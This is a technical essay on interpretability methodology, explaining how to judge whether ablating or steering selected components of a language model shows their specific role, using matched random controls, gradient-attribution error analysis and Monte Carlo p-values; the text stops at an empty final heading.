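# Selector specificity in activation interventions: telling a component's own role from generic disruption

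## The question and the terms it needs

Selector specificity is a measure from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In a common experiment, a researcher scores the internal parts of a language model, disables the few that score highest, and sees some behaviour get worse. For example, the model might stop completing a pattern or lose its ability to do sums. The drop may occur because those parts produce the behaviour, or it may be generic disruption. Disabling any set of parts at the same depth gives the later layers inputs unlike those of training, which can hurt a behaviour whatever the disabled parts encoded. Selector specificity is the drop from disabling the highest-scoring parts minus the drop from disabling comparable parts chosen at random.

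### The parts of a model

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it; each one computes something from it and adds the result. This running sum is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

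x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from the last state of the stream. A logit is a raw score that the model converts into the probability that the token comes next. Because everything enters the stream by addition, we can define one part's contribution and remove it.

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far, takes information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, 144 in all. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024)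 uses "neuron" for each number that comes out of this step's nonlinear function. Each neuron's value sets how strongly the step adds one fixed vector to the stream.

Researchers also intervene on weight rows, learned features and other directions in activation space. A weight row is one row of a weight matrix, containing the weights used to compute a single output number. A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations, which are the numbers a model computes on a given input. These features are usually found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The other directions can be found by any method. "Component" here means any head, neuron, weight row, feature or direction.

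### Ways to disturb them

Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or by replacing it with its average over some collection of inputs (mean ablation). According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the collection and preserves what is constant. For example, if every prompt in the collection is an English question about a city, a head's average output still reflects that the text is English and a question, and loses only which city it concerns. Zero ablation removes the constant part as well, and zero has no special meaning inside the network. If a head normally adds much the same large vector on every input, zeroing it gives the later layers an input they never received in training.

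Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post that proposes a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, objects to both. When people call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output holds no information relevant to the task. Deleting the component tests a different claim, that the model would work as well without it. The post recommends resampling, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement has all the usual properties of that component's activations except a connection to the present input.

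In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher inserts an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If they shift towards "Paris", the activation carried information about the landmark. If the activation comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the experiment locates where the model represents the language of the text. Ablating the activation would hurt the answer if it held either kind of information, so the researcher could not tell which it held.

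Steering adds something instead of removing it. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction v, the steering vector, to the residual stream to try to push behaviour one way, for example towards refusing a request. The same ambiguity arises, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what the model writes.

All this assumes that the code works as described, which may not be true for single heads. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after that multiplication removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing implementation. On a task of copying word sequences, the faulty version's effects for the 144 heads had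 a correlation of 0.057 with those of the correct version, and the two versions' five most important heads did not overlap.

### Selected sets and matched controls

A selector is a rule that scores components and chooses which ones to intervene on, usually the few with the highest scores. Some scores are crude, such as the size of a component's weights or its average activation on sample text. A gradient-based selector uses how much a chosen output would change if the component's activation changed slightly, or a closely related quantity. Gradient-based selectors are appealing largely because they save computation. Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas gradients give approximate scores for all of them at once. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven selectors on weight rows,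 including a random one as a baseline.

Write S for the set that a selector picks. The effect of intervening on it is a difference between two scores on the target task:

E(S) = score of the intact model − score with S intervened on

The score may be accuracy or the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. Huang uses log-probability. A positive E(S) means harm. E(S) should be measured on examples that were not used to choose S (held-out evaluation), because a selector that searches hundreds of components will pick some that looked important only by chance on the examples used for selection. Huang made 200 copying examples, chose heads on half of them and measured E(S) on the other half.

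E(S) alone does not separate the two readings of the drop. For that one needs matched controls: random sets that share stated properties with S, such as size, but not its identity. Write C for such a set. Then

selector specificity = E(S) − average of E(C) over many matched controls C

What the subtraction removes depends on which properties the controls share with S. Controls should at least match S in size. Matching depth is almost as important, because selectors differ in which layers they pick from. In *MechSparse*, a 2026 study of a 36-layer model, a selector based on activation size made 65% of its picks in the last twelve layers, against 46% for a selector based on measured causal effects. Controls drawn from the whole model will differ from S in depth as well as in identity, so a difference in effect could come from either. A layer-matched control has as many components in each layer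 as S has. Three of Huang's five selected heads were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last. Each layer-matched control therefore contained three of the nine other heads in the first layer and one other head from each of the second and last layers.

Averaging over several random sets also matters because a single set can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that one random set in the model Pythia 1B gave a reading of 36.05%, while eight further sets averaged 8.02%.

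Matched controls are one of several kinds of null comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. This guards against reporting structure that did not come from training. Matched controls keep the trained network and randomise only the choice of components, so they test the selector.

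### An invented example

Suppose a model names the capital of a country correctly 90% of the time. A gradient-based selector picks 20 heads, and disabling them lowers accuracy to 40%, so E(S) is 50 points. Disabling random sets of 20 other heads from the same layers lowers accuracy to 45% on average, so E(C) is 45 points and selector specificity is 5. Only 5 of the 50 points depend on which heads the selector chose, so the 50-point drop is not strong evidence that the selector found the heads for capitals.

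In the opposite case, the random sets leave accuracy at 88%. E(C) is then 2 points and selector specificity is 48, so nearly the whole drop depends on which heads are selected. The result for the selected heads is the same in both cases, so readers of a paper that reported only that result couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The 5-point result does not prove that the selected heads do nothing for capitals. If sixty heads in those layers share the job, most random sets of 20 will include some of them, so intervening on those sets will also do damage. Accuracy may also have reached its floor. If the test is multiple choice and guessing scores 40%, intervening on the selected heads has already reduced the model to chance, and accuracy can't fall any further to reflect more harm. Huang encountered a real floor with GPT-2 small, which answered 0.0% of the arithmetic questions correctly even when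 intact, so an intervention could lower log-probability but not accuracy.

Real results can resemble the unwelcome outcome in the example. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), random heads from the same layers of GPT-Neo reached 97.1% on the paper's measure of damage, so the paper treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

The comparison is not new. Redwood Research's post cites a study of small networks that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. The post describes the study as showing that ablating a network's key frequencies greatly raises its error, while ablating random other frequencies has no effect. The study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), went further than a random sample. The researchers ablated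 each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn, and only ablating the five key ones hurt performance. Testing every option is seldom practical in a language model. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from GPT-2 small's 144, so researchers sample. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) samples even for modular addition, with 20 random draws of frequencies per network.

### Three questions that need separate answers

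Selector specificity is about whether it matters which components the researcher chose. People often have two other questions, and it is easy to confuse the three.

Task specificity is whether the damage stays within the target behaviour, and measuring it requires other tasks, not other components. A content test checks whether the behaviour follows the information that the components carry, by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes to match. The literature uses "specificity" in more than one sense. Eswar and colleagues call a selector's top rows "specific" when a layer-matched control fails to reproduce their effect, which is selector specificity. Huang's "specificity" statistic compares the harm to copying with the harm to arithmetic, which is task specificity.

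In the favourable version of the invented example, selector specificity is 48 points, but the 20 heads might keep track of word order, which nearly every task needs. Disabling them would then ruin capitals, arithmetic and grammar alike, while disabling random heads from the same layers would not. The choice of heads would matter a great deal, even though the heads aren't specific to capitals. Huang's five heads raise this doubt in a real case. None of 1,000 random sets and none of 1,000 layer-matched sets harmed copying as much. But about 8% of random sets harmed copying more than arithmetic by at least as wide a margin, and about 27% did in a bigger rerun.

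If the damage does stay within capitals, the heads might carry the name of the country, or they might carry only a signal that the answer should be a capital, while other components carry the country's name. Ablation produces the same narrow damage in both cases. Patching can distinguish them by inserting the heads' activations from a prompt about France into a prompt about Japan. If the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, the heads carry the country. If it stays at Tokyo, they do not, though they may well carry something else, and the next test would be a patch from a prompt about Japan's currency.

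Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show that a patch can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to its content. They studied Pythia models early in training on sentences where one name appears twice and another, the correct continuation, appears once. At that stage the models tend to prefer the repeated name. Replacing the residual stream at that name's second mention with the state from a similar prompt shifted the logit difference between the two names by 0.953 toward the correct one. Replacing it with random noise of the same norm shifted the difference by 0.920. The improvement therefore came from removing the old state, almost regardless of what replaced it. By contrast, when they changed the name that a selected set of heads received from the first mention, the heads' output followed the new name in all four models tested.

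Huang ranks claims of this kind in five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodable information, an effect of intervening, a specific causal contribution, and an account of the mechanism. Huang places the five copying heads at the third level because they beat their matched controls but did not reliably show task specificity. The ranking is sensible as a measure of how much a claim asserts, but the tests behind it do not come in a fixed order. If sixty heads all copy the country's name, patching the selected 20 may well move the answer towards Paris, but so may patching any other 20 of the sixty. The selected set would then pass a content test, while a comparison with matched controls would show little difference between it and the other heads.

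## What a gradient score measures and what a random perturbation does

A gradient-based selector uses the slope of the output at a component's current activation, and that slope exists whether or not the component is involved in the behaviour.

### The first-order estimate

Take one component with activation a on some prompt, and let M(a) be the output score of interest, for example the log-probability of the right answer. Everything else about the prompt and the model stays fixed. An intervention changes a to a + δ. The gradient g lists the slope of M with respect to each number in a. Over a short enough distance M is nearly straight, so

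M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a is the single number 3 and the slope there is 2, lowering a to 2.9 lowers M by about 0.2. One backward pass through the model, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives g for every component at once.

Different choices of δ produce the familiar scores. Zero ablation sets δ = −a, so its harm (intact score minus ablated score) is about g · a, which researchers call gradient times activation. Patching sets δ = a′ − a, where a′ is the component's activation on a second prompt, and g · (a′ − a) is the attribution patching estimate. Using the component's average activation as a′ gives an estimate for mean ablation.

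Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line from a′ to a. For a single component the result is exact, because adding up slope times distance along a path gives the whole change:

M(a) − M(a′) = (average of g along the line) · (a − a′)

This takes more computation because each component needs its own path and several gradients along it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the computation at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. Moving all the components along one shared path needs less computation, but the method then divides the total change among them, and one component's share is not the effect of changing it alone.

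Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, back to the component of interest. At steps where gradients can mislead, such as normalisation, it uses fixed rules instead. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes relevance patching as attribution patching with these propagation coefficients instead of gradients.

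### Sensitivity is not content

All these scores measure how much M responds, or would respond, to a change in the component, not what the component encodes. A component whose activation is 5 on every prompt holds no information about the prompt, but if the slope is 2, gradient times activation still gives it a score of 10. Zeroing it may also do real harm. Attribution patching has the advantage of giving it a score of 0, because its activation is the same on both prompts. However, attribution patching can still give a high score to a component that carries a difference between the prompts other than the one the researcher had in mind.

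A layer can also contain information that the output does not respond to there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, and the classifier identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Billa then added the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts to the residual stream. At early layers, this did not change the probability of the target word. In a test, steering answers from London towards Paris worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer.

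A gradient score measures how sensitive the output is to a component, not what the component encodes. Ablating a gradient-chosen set can therefore disrupt a behaviour more than ablating random sets, even if the chosen set doesn't encode that behaviour. Suppose that a model multiplies everything by a scale s just before reading out its answer, so the logit for the right answer is s × u, where u depends on the question. If s is 2 and u is 3 for a question about capitals, the gradient with respect to s is 3, and gradient times activation is 6, which is the entire logit. A selector aimed at capitals will rank s first, and ablating s will do far more damage than ablating a random component. For an arithmetic question with u = 4, the score is 8, and s ranks first again. It scores highly on both questions because it scales every answer, although it encodes nothing specific to capitals or arithmetic.

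Real transformers have steps of this kind. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so a component with a large output can change how strongly every other component's contribution gets through. More generally, by the chain rule, an early component's slope is a sum over routes to the output, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. A component that feeds a heavily used route can therefore score highly for almost any output. It is a warning sign if the same components also rank highest for an unrelated output. Comparison with random components does not detect this problem, because random components are mostly not on the shared route.

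### Where the estimate fails

So far the straight-line approximation has been taken at face value. Ablation and patching are not small changes, however, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients are "inherently local" and can misjudge importance in a highly nonlinear model. The missing part has a standard form:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

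H is the Hessian, the table of how each slope changes as each number in the activation changes, and the remainder grows with the cube of the size of δ. Zhang and Wang found that curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, such as that from a neuron's own nonlinear function, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Earlier corrections used the local curvature, but correcting with it gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

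One proposed check on each estimate is the size of the omitted second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, divided by the size of the estimate, g · δ. When this ratio is near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate, so the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Computing the ratio takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. Adding the omitted term back in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

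Saturation is an extreme case of curvature. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. It then passes the raw scores through a softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's raw score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the score starts at 6 on this curve, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Patching in a key that lowers the score by 12 reduces the weight to 0.002. The linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.03, so a selector using this estimate would rank the key as unimportant even though it controls nearly all of the head's attention.

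*AtP* (2024) documented this failure in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, with many false negatives among keys and queries. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. For all keys and queries together, this takes less computation than two ordinary runs. How much saturation matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its raw score changes by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. In its measurements, replacing a whole state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Directions found by optimisation could change the score by the larger amount needed, and their unintended effects came largely through attention.

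Cancellation also hides important components when their direct effect on the output and their indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, *AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the same effects don't cancel in every estimate. The evidence that cancellation caused the false negatives is mixed. Of the three worst that this procedure corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

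Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that such errors don't average out over many prompts, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Selectors usually keep only a handful of components, so a few large errors can change which ones they keep. The recurrence of errors across prompts also makes correction possible. Measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the other estimates cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual completion task.

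Selectors score components one at a time, but researchers usually disable them as a set, so the scores can miss interactions. Suppose that M = min(1, x + y), where x and y are the activations of two components, both equal to 1. Either component alone gives full performance, so removing one has no effect, and the slope is zero for both. Removing both takes M from 1 to 0. A gradient-based selector would miss both components, and so would a selector that ablated each component in turn. In the expansion, a joint intervention adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for each pair of components, and a set of 20 has 190 pairs.

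*AtP* had to assume that such terms are small, because some of its baselines and its method for bounding missed effects treat the effect of a set as roughly the sum of its members' effects. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption by intervening on pairs of components in GPT-2 small and subtracting the two separate effects from the joint one. On a measure of gender bias, the differences for pairs of heads in three layers ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.005. For pairs of whole feed-forward layers on another dataset, they ranged from about −37 to 11. They conclude that linear approximations "do not hold in general", which seems right, though the size of the problem clearly varies with the components. It may also vary with the measure. Their bias score uses ratios of probabilities, which are not linear in the logits,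 so some of the deviation could arise even if the components' contributions added up.

These errors affect which components get into S, but not the measurement of E(S), because the researcher measures it by intervening. When the selector misses a strong component, E(S) falls, and the component stays in the pool for matched controls, where it raises E(C). Both changes reduce selector specificity. A low value may therefore mean that the selector chose poorly, rather than that the behaviour is spread over many components. Comparing several selectors under the same intervention, as Eswar and colleagues do, helps distinguish these two explanations.

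### Random directions in 4,096 dimensions

The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction of the same length. This control is weak because a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions at each position. If we draw a vector of length 1 isotropically in that space (with every direction equally likely), its squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/4,096. This is true for any set of perpendicular axes, including one with an axis along the gradient. The vector's coordinate on that axis is the cosine of its angle with the gradient, so the cosine has a root-mean-square value of 1/64.

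To first order, a step of length r along the gradient changes M by r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. A random step of length r typically changes M by r‖g‖/64 and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The gradient step therefore has about 64 times the effect, whatever the gradient encodes. The ratio would be the same if M were the log-probability of an irrelevant token, such as "banana" after a question about tax law.

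A vector can beat 1,000 isotropic random directions without pointing close to the gradient. At an angle of 84 degrees, its cosine with the gradient is 0.1 and its first-order effect is 6.4 times the typical random one. Fewer than one random direction in a billion would match that effect. Passing this test is therefore good evidence that a vector is not almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, but little evidence of anything else.

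Real activations are also far from isotropic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found GPT-2 more sensitive to a push towards a real activation than to a push in a random direction. A steering vector made from real activations may therefore have a larger effect than isotropic noise just because of what it is made from. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes controls that mix real activations, or artificial ones with the same covariance (the same pattern of variation across directions). It also identifies a flaw in an earlier control that pushed from the current activation towards another one, which subtracts part of the current activation as well as adding part of the other.

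The factor of 64 does not apply to sets of heads or neurons. Ablating a random head removes a vector that the model itself wrote to the residual stream, probably in directions that later layers use. A random set of heads is therefore a harder control to beat than a random direction.

### How much of a random push reaches the output?

The geometry implies that a random direction has little effect on one chosen score. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the stronger claim that most of a random perturbation does not show in the output at all. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every number in the residual stream at one layer. Steering with v changes the logits by about Jv. If some direction n has Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding any multiple of n to v leaves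 its steering effect unchanged. Directions like n make up the null space of J. If it contains even one direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, and the model's own direction for, say, politeness is non-identifiable, meaning that no observation of the output can show which of these vectors it is. The proof assumes that the linear approximation holds, and the equivalence holds on all prompts only if n lies in the null space for all of them.

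That argument is sound within its assumptions. The paper's estimate of the null space, 86% to 94% of activation space, is much less secure. (Even taken at face value, the percentage refers to squared length. If 94% of that is invisible, the visible part still has 24% of the original length.)

Venkatesh and Kurapath based their estimate on recorded activations rather than on J. They counted the directions along which activations varied by more than a small threshold across 200 prompts, and treated the rest as null. They found 57 to 63 varying directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But pushing activations along a direction in which they hardly vary may still affect the output. Activations from 200 prompts can also vary along at most 200 directions, so this method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's space as null regardless of the model's properties.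 Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their null space coincides with that of J. Their percentages also do not match their formula, which divides the number of null directions by the total. The formula gives about 98.5% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen, whereas the printed figures match a calculation with 1,000 as the total.

The paper's logit measurements are also evidence against near-total invisibility. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to v moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The paper also compares this with a random direction, but in that condition the random vector replaced v instead of being added to it. Because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, replacing v with one of equal length shifts the activation about √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. The paper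 stresses that the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the random one, but a ratio of about 0.71 would appear even if the model treated every direction alike, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

The behavioural results support the basic idea better. Classifiers rated the steered text for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a perpendicular vector changed the ratings by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which the paper counts as negligible. The added vectors in this test had length 1 instead of the length of v, so some may have had little effect only because they were small. Still, it is plausible that many different vectors produce the same rating. If so, a steering vector's success on a behavioural test is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

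### Deletion, spoofing and depth

If the first-order effect of a random push is small and as likely to help as to hurt, systematic damage must come from higher-order terms. Some of it comes from the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ. For a random step of length r in d dimensions, this term averages ½r² times the mean curvature over all d directions. Unlike the first-order term, it doesn't average to zero, and doubling the length of the push quadruples its average. Generic disruption should therefore be slight for small pushes and can become serious for large ones.

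Ablation has a more concrete source of generic damage. Li and Janson separate two effects of replacing an activation: deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. If a head carries the name Japan and the replacement carries France, later layers may treat the prompt as a question about France. If the other heads still carry Japan, later layers receive a contradictory combination that may never have occurred in training, and their outputs can become incoherent. Li and Janson want to measure only deletion, but an ablation experiment measures both effects together.

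Optimal ablation reduces the spoofing by replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average, which is found by gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore be spoofing. For the hypothetical component that is always 5, the best constant is 5 and the damage is zero, so all the damage from zeroing it was spoofing.

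Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so at least 89%, 82% and 67% of the damage from those methods, respectively, was spoofing. The resampling result counts against Redwood Research's recommendation of that method. A resampled activation describes a different prompt, so it conflicts with everything else in the stream. Patching from a prompt that differed only in the names did much better, with optimal ablation doing 88.9% as much damage. These medians cover all heads and feed-forward blocks, many of which may hardly matter for the task, so the shares could be quite different for the few that a selector picks.

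Subtracting E(C) from E(S) removes spoofing only if the selected and random components produce similar amounts of it. Gradient times activation favours components with large activations, and setting a large activation to zero moves it further from its normal value than zeroing a small one. A selected set may therefore have a larger effect than controls of the same size and depth partly because ablating it causes more spoofing.

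An abnormal state does not always cause visible damage. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, which can activate pathways that are normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls this shift harmless when later computation ignores it, and pernicious when such a pathway produces the expected behaviour by a mechanism the model never uses on its own. A pernicious shift makes the experiment look successful. The 2025 paper offers no general method for telling the two kinds of shift apart, and in a real network there is no known ground truth to check against.

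How far a disturbance spreads also depends on the layer. Billa measures this with small random pushes:

λ(ℓ) = average over 10 random unit vectors ε of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α, with α = 0.01‖h‖

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ, f is the rest of the model from that layer to the logits, and the bars denote length. Each push is 1% as long as h, and λ is the distance the logits move per unit of push. For such small pushes, λ is close to the overall size of J (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. This is the earlier 1/64 calculation applied to all the logits at once. The model's answer may stay the same even when λ is high, because the movement may be spread over about 256,000 tokens.

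On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, λ fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. The same small random push therefore moves the logits about 3.5 times as far at layer 25 as at layer 24. Large interventions such as ablation may not follow this ratio, but the jump is a good reason to draw controls from the same layers as the selected components rather than from nearby ones.

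## Random sets of the same size from the same layers

In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, each prompt consists of four random common words followed by the first three again, for example "apple river chair moon. apple river chair". The correct next word is the fourth, "moon", and the intact model gets 99.5% of these prompts right. Huang measures the log-probability of the correct word instead of accuracy, because disabling a head could make the model much less sure of that word without changing its first choice. The intact model averages −0.83 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44.

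### Five heads out of 144

Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on the 100 discovery examples and kept the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On the 100 held-out examples, zeroing one of these five lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats per head for 1,000 random sets of five heads from anywhere in the model, and 0.051 for 1,000 layer-matched sets. The middle 90% of the layer-matched sets fell between 0.001 and 0.098. Selector specificity against the layer-matched sets is therefore 0.361 nats, or 88% of the effect, so the depth of the selected heads explains little of it.

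All these figures are averages of five separate ablations, because Huang never disabled the five heads together. Once the 144 single-head effects have been measured, the controls need no further runs of the model, since the effect of any random set is the average of five of those effects. However, the experiment leaves out interactions between heads. Disabling the five together could have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, which is 2.06 nats.

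The layer-matched draws also exclude the selected heads, whereas the random draws come from all 144 heads and sometimes include one. An average of 0.029 nats over 144 heads implies a total of about 4.2. The five selected heads account for about half of that, so the average for the other 139 would be about 0.015. This difference is small compared with 0.412, but it would matter in a closer comparison, because including a selected head in the control makes the selector look worse.

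Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. Intervening on the selected heads increased the loss by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random sets and 0.054 for layer-matched sets.

All these results depend on code that actually disables one head at a time. The faulty implementation that Huang found, which zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, also failed on DistilGPT2. Its head-by-head effects correlated at 0.001 with the correct ones, compared with 0.057 in GPT-2 small, and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

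Matched controls would probably not have exposed this error. The same faulty code would have produced the control effects too, and five mixed slices chosen for doing the most harm could easily do more harm than random mixed slices on new examples. The comparison would have looked just as good, but it would have tested slices of the mixture rather than heads. Huang's safeguard is a set of tests, run before the experiment, to check that the code zeroes only the requested head's output, and does so before the mixing, and that switching the intervention off restores the original output exactly.

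### What the p-value can and cannot reach

Huang reports p = 0.001 against both kinds of control. With B control sets, of which k do at least as much damage as the selected set, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the selector were no better than chance, its set would be one more random draw. All B + 1 sets would then be equally likely to rank first, so the selected set would beat all the others with probability 1/(B + 1). The added ones count the selected set itself. Without them, a selected set that beat every control would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. Huang had k = 0 and B = 1,000, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

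The formula sets a floor that depends only on the number of draws:

| Control sets drawn | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Published comparisons use almost every row of this table. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) disables selected heads to make models less likely to misread a picture that has a misleading word written on it. Disabling one random set of heads from the same layers gave nearly the same accuracy on the easy and medium test sets, within five answers out of 3,166. On the hard set, disabling the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than disabling the random ones, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. A single random draw can't show whether 28 answers is an unusually large difference between two sets of this kind. The paper notes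 this limitation and does not claim that its selection is better in this test.

For one comparison in *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) drew three random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected subset. The task was to make an audio model describe a chosen speaker out of six by shifting the heads' attention towards that speaker. In Qwen2-Audio, the subset of 34 heads succeeded on 27.5% of trials, while the random sets succeeded on 35.8%, 68.3% and 89.2%, on average 37 points more. Das points out that a subset no different from the random ones would still come last of the four a quarter of the time.

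With twenty random draws, a selected set reaches p < 0.05 only if it beats all twenty. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested selected sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and none of them beat all twenty on a measure of steerability. The lowest p-value was 0.14, meaning two of the twenty layer-matched random sets did at least as well as the selected set. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The paper increased the number of draws to 250 for two other comparisons.

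A small p-value also doesn't mean the gap is large. If all 1,000 controls had effects between 0.050 and 0.051 nats and the selected set had an effect of 0.052, p would be 0.001 even though the choice of heads hardly mattered. It helps to report the difference and the spread of the controls alongside the p-value, as Huang does.

Huang's interval for the selected heads, 0.353 to 0.474 nats, comes from resampling the test examples, so it describes how much the result would change with other prompts. The interval for the controls describes how much the result changes with other heads, and Das found that this variation can be far larger. In the audio model Ultravox, five layer-matched sets of 29 heads succeeded on between 0.8% and 65.0% of trials, while the selected subset of that size succeeded on 38.3%. A researcher who drew only one of the five could have concluded that the subset was much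 better than random heads, or much worse. More test examples would have narrowed the first interval but not reduced the variation between sets of heads, so Das gives no interval from resampled examples for the difference between a fixed set and random ones.

The spread varies with the model and the set size. Five layer-matched sets of 34 heads in Qwen2-Audio all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%. Larger sets average over more heads, but their spread isn't always narrower. Going from 29 to 71 heads shrank the range in Ultravox from 64 points to 26, while going from 34 to 66 heads widened it in Qwen2-Audio from 2.5 points to 16. Das offers no explanation. Until someone finds one, the only way to learn the spread for a given model and set size is to draw several sets and measure it.

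### Why the best scores need fresh data

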